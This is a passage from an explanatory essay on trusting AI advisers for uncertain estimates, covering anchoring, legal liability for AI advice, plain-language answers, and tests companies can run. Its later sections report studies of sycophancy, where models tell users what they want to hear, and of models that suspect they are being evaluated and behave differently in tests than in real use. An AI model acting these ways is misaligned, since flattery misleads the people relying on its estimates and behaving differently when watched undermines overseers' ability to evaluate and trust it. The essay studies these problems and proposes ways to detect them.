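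Sparse evidence may make anchoring worse. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models (2026)* cites earlier work in which models with low confidence were easily swayed even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist. Better models may not solve the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments (2026)* cites one study in which reasoning models were less affected during price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models were still affected after being told to ignore the anchor.

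A track record should therefore be tied to a specific procedure, including the model version, the form users fill in and the tools the adviser can use. If any of these changes, the record no longer applies until the company reruns its stored cases. With 100 cases, the company would usually notice if coverage fell from 80% to 65%. A rerun might take an afternoon, whereas no company could have a newly hired estimator redo 20 years of its estimates. But the company has to keep the stored cases out of later models' training data and add new cases to the set.

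### Who answers for AI advice

Named people are usually accountable for a reserves estimate. A licensing board can discipline an engineer, a client can sue, and regulators can fine a company that misleads investors, as they did with Shell. An AI model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so its signature can't give readers the assurance that an engineer's signature gives on an audit letter.

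Courts and regulators instead look to the people and companies around the model.

| Who may have to answer | Why | Example or current position |
|---|---|---|
| A professional who relies on the answer | Professional duties still apply | In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented |
| A company that offers AI advice to its customers | The company is responsible for what it tells them | In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare |
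| The model's developer | Contract, negligence or product liability law | Largely unsettled, and developers' standard terms usually limit what customers can claim |

A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people will be able to claim for injury or damage to personal property without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a company's lost profits, so an oil company that funded a bad plan because of an AI adviser's estimate could not use the directive to claim against the developer.

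The missing signature matters most for reserves audits, which depend on a qualified person's willingness to take responsibility for an opinion, and less for calibration. The Norwegian forecasts came from licensed operators that answered to a government, but most of their ranges were still too narrow. Bratvold and colleagues found that some operators had submitted low and high figures identical to the central one. Liability probably deters dishonesty more than it deters overconfidence, because overconfident forecasters don't expect to be wrong. It could also make AI advice less useful if developers protect themselves by training models to give vague answers.

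A company can restore some accountability by having a named engineer adopt the adviser's estimate and sign it. The engineer needs enough time to check the work and the authority to reject it. Someone who signs 50 reports a day can take the blame for errors but can hardly check the work.

### Readers without training

Reserves reports go mainly to engineers, lenders and analysts, who can learn once what "proved" and "P90" mean. But anyone can ask an AI adviser a question. A homeowner who sends a photograph of a cracked wall won't know those terms and may never ask another technical question.

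This weakens the case for a standard vocabulary and a six-part format, but the adviser can present the same analysis differently to different readers. An engineer might get three possible causes of the crack, with a probability for each and the measurements that would distinguish them. The homeowner might get two sentences: "This is probably harmless shrinkage, but there is about a one-in-ten chance that the foundation is moving. Mark the ends of the crack today, and call a structural engineer if it grows."

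An AI adviser's answers to the engineer and the homeowner should give the same probability of a moving foundation. If it told the engineer 10% and the homeowner "nothing to worry about", it would hide the risk from the person least able to find it. Unlike a printed reserves report, an AI adviser can also answer follow-up questions, although untrained readers may not know what to ask.

### Pleasing the user

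Oil companies usually gain from high estimates, so one can guess the direction of their bias and correct for it, as the Norwegian correction factors did.

AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The direction of the error therefore depends on the user. A manager who hopes to approve a plan may get an estimate that is 20% too high, and a sceptical lender may get one that is 20% too low. If the model advises equal numbers of both, every answer is wrong but the average error is zero, so no single multiplier will help.

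The pressure comes partly from users' preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)*, people rated the quality of a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher and trusted it more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer that trains its models on user ratings may therefore reward agreement by accident.

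In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions, then tested how often it agreed with users' opinions and how accurate it was when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Standing instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy above agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
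| Put agreement above accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people also discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default version, which had no special instructions. In this study, then, developers would have lost approval by making the model more objective. But they would not have gained any by making it more flattering, because the sycophantic versions did no better than the default.

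The topics were far from engineering, and a company can accept a less agreeable adviser in return for 22 points of accuracy. The company usually chooses the software, rather than the individual manager, so it can judge the adviser by outcomes. Bratvold and colleagues similarly blame the oil forecasting system more than the individuals in it, and recommend that companies tie incentives and promotions to unbiased forecasts.

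Sycophancy can be hard to detect because users sometimes know things. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that the fault in the example field is open, and a geologist whose judgements are right 70% of the time says that it is. By Bayes' rule, the chance should rise to 78%:

**(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78**

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated justified changes like this from flattery by attributing the same opinion either to an unnamed third party or to the user. Suppose the adviser gives 78% when told that a geologist thinks the fault is open, and 90% when told that the user thinks so. If the two people are equally qualified, the extra 12 points are probably flattery. The paper found such shifts in several models, on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. Training the models to follow Bayes' rule reduced the shifts.

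The form of the pressure also matters. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan et al., 2026) tested models on financial tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly or moderately when users contradicted the right answer, but most models failed when they received information about a user's preferences that conflicted with it. An AI adviser might therefore keep its estimate when a manager disputes it, yet change it after reading a note in the files that the manager favours large projects. The paper also tested filtering the input with another model. An oil company could similarly remove hopes, budgets and targets from a request before the adviser estimates the volume, and bring them back for the decision.

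An ordinary calibration test may not detect sycophancy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning (2026)* trained a model to be sycophantic and measured its confidence on multiple-choice questions. Despite the title, the calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A company therefore also needs the test described earlier, in which some requests reveal what the user hopes to hear.

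### Models that suspect a test

An estimator knows that an auditor may read the report, but can't give the auditor one estimate and the company another. An AI model that can tell tests from real use might behave differently in each.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK's AISI, draws on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

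The 96% figure shows how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed its behaviour. Anthropic came closer to measuring that in its own audits, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. It found evidence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's, that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the effect made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

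A model can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed thoughts about testing from its reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. That fits the usual worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and wrong descriptions had opposite effects.

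None of these studies measured numerical ranges, so they don't show that calibration tests are unreliable. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't learn from this how much oil a field produced, but it could express its uncertainty differently. If it expects the test to reward caution, it might give wider ranges than it gives a manager, and the test would then overstate how often the manager's ranges contain the true value. If it expects the test to reward only right answers, it might guess more confidently than usual.

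A company can check whether a model gives wider ranges in open tests without knowing any true answers. It could submit 50 real requests twice each, once as the user wrote them and once under the heading "Calibration benchmark". If the ranges are much wider under the heading, coverage measured in open tests will overstate coverage in use. The requests should keep their original files and typing errors, because a model might respond to artificial-looking requests as it would to a test, even without the heading. The company can also score the ranges the model gave in ordinary work, once the outcomes are known.
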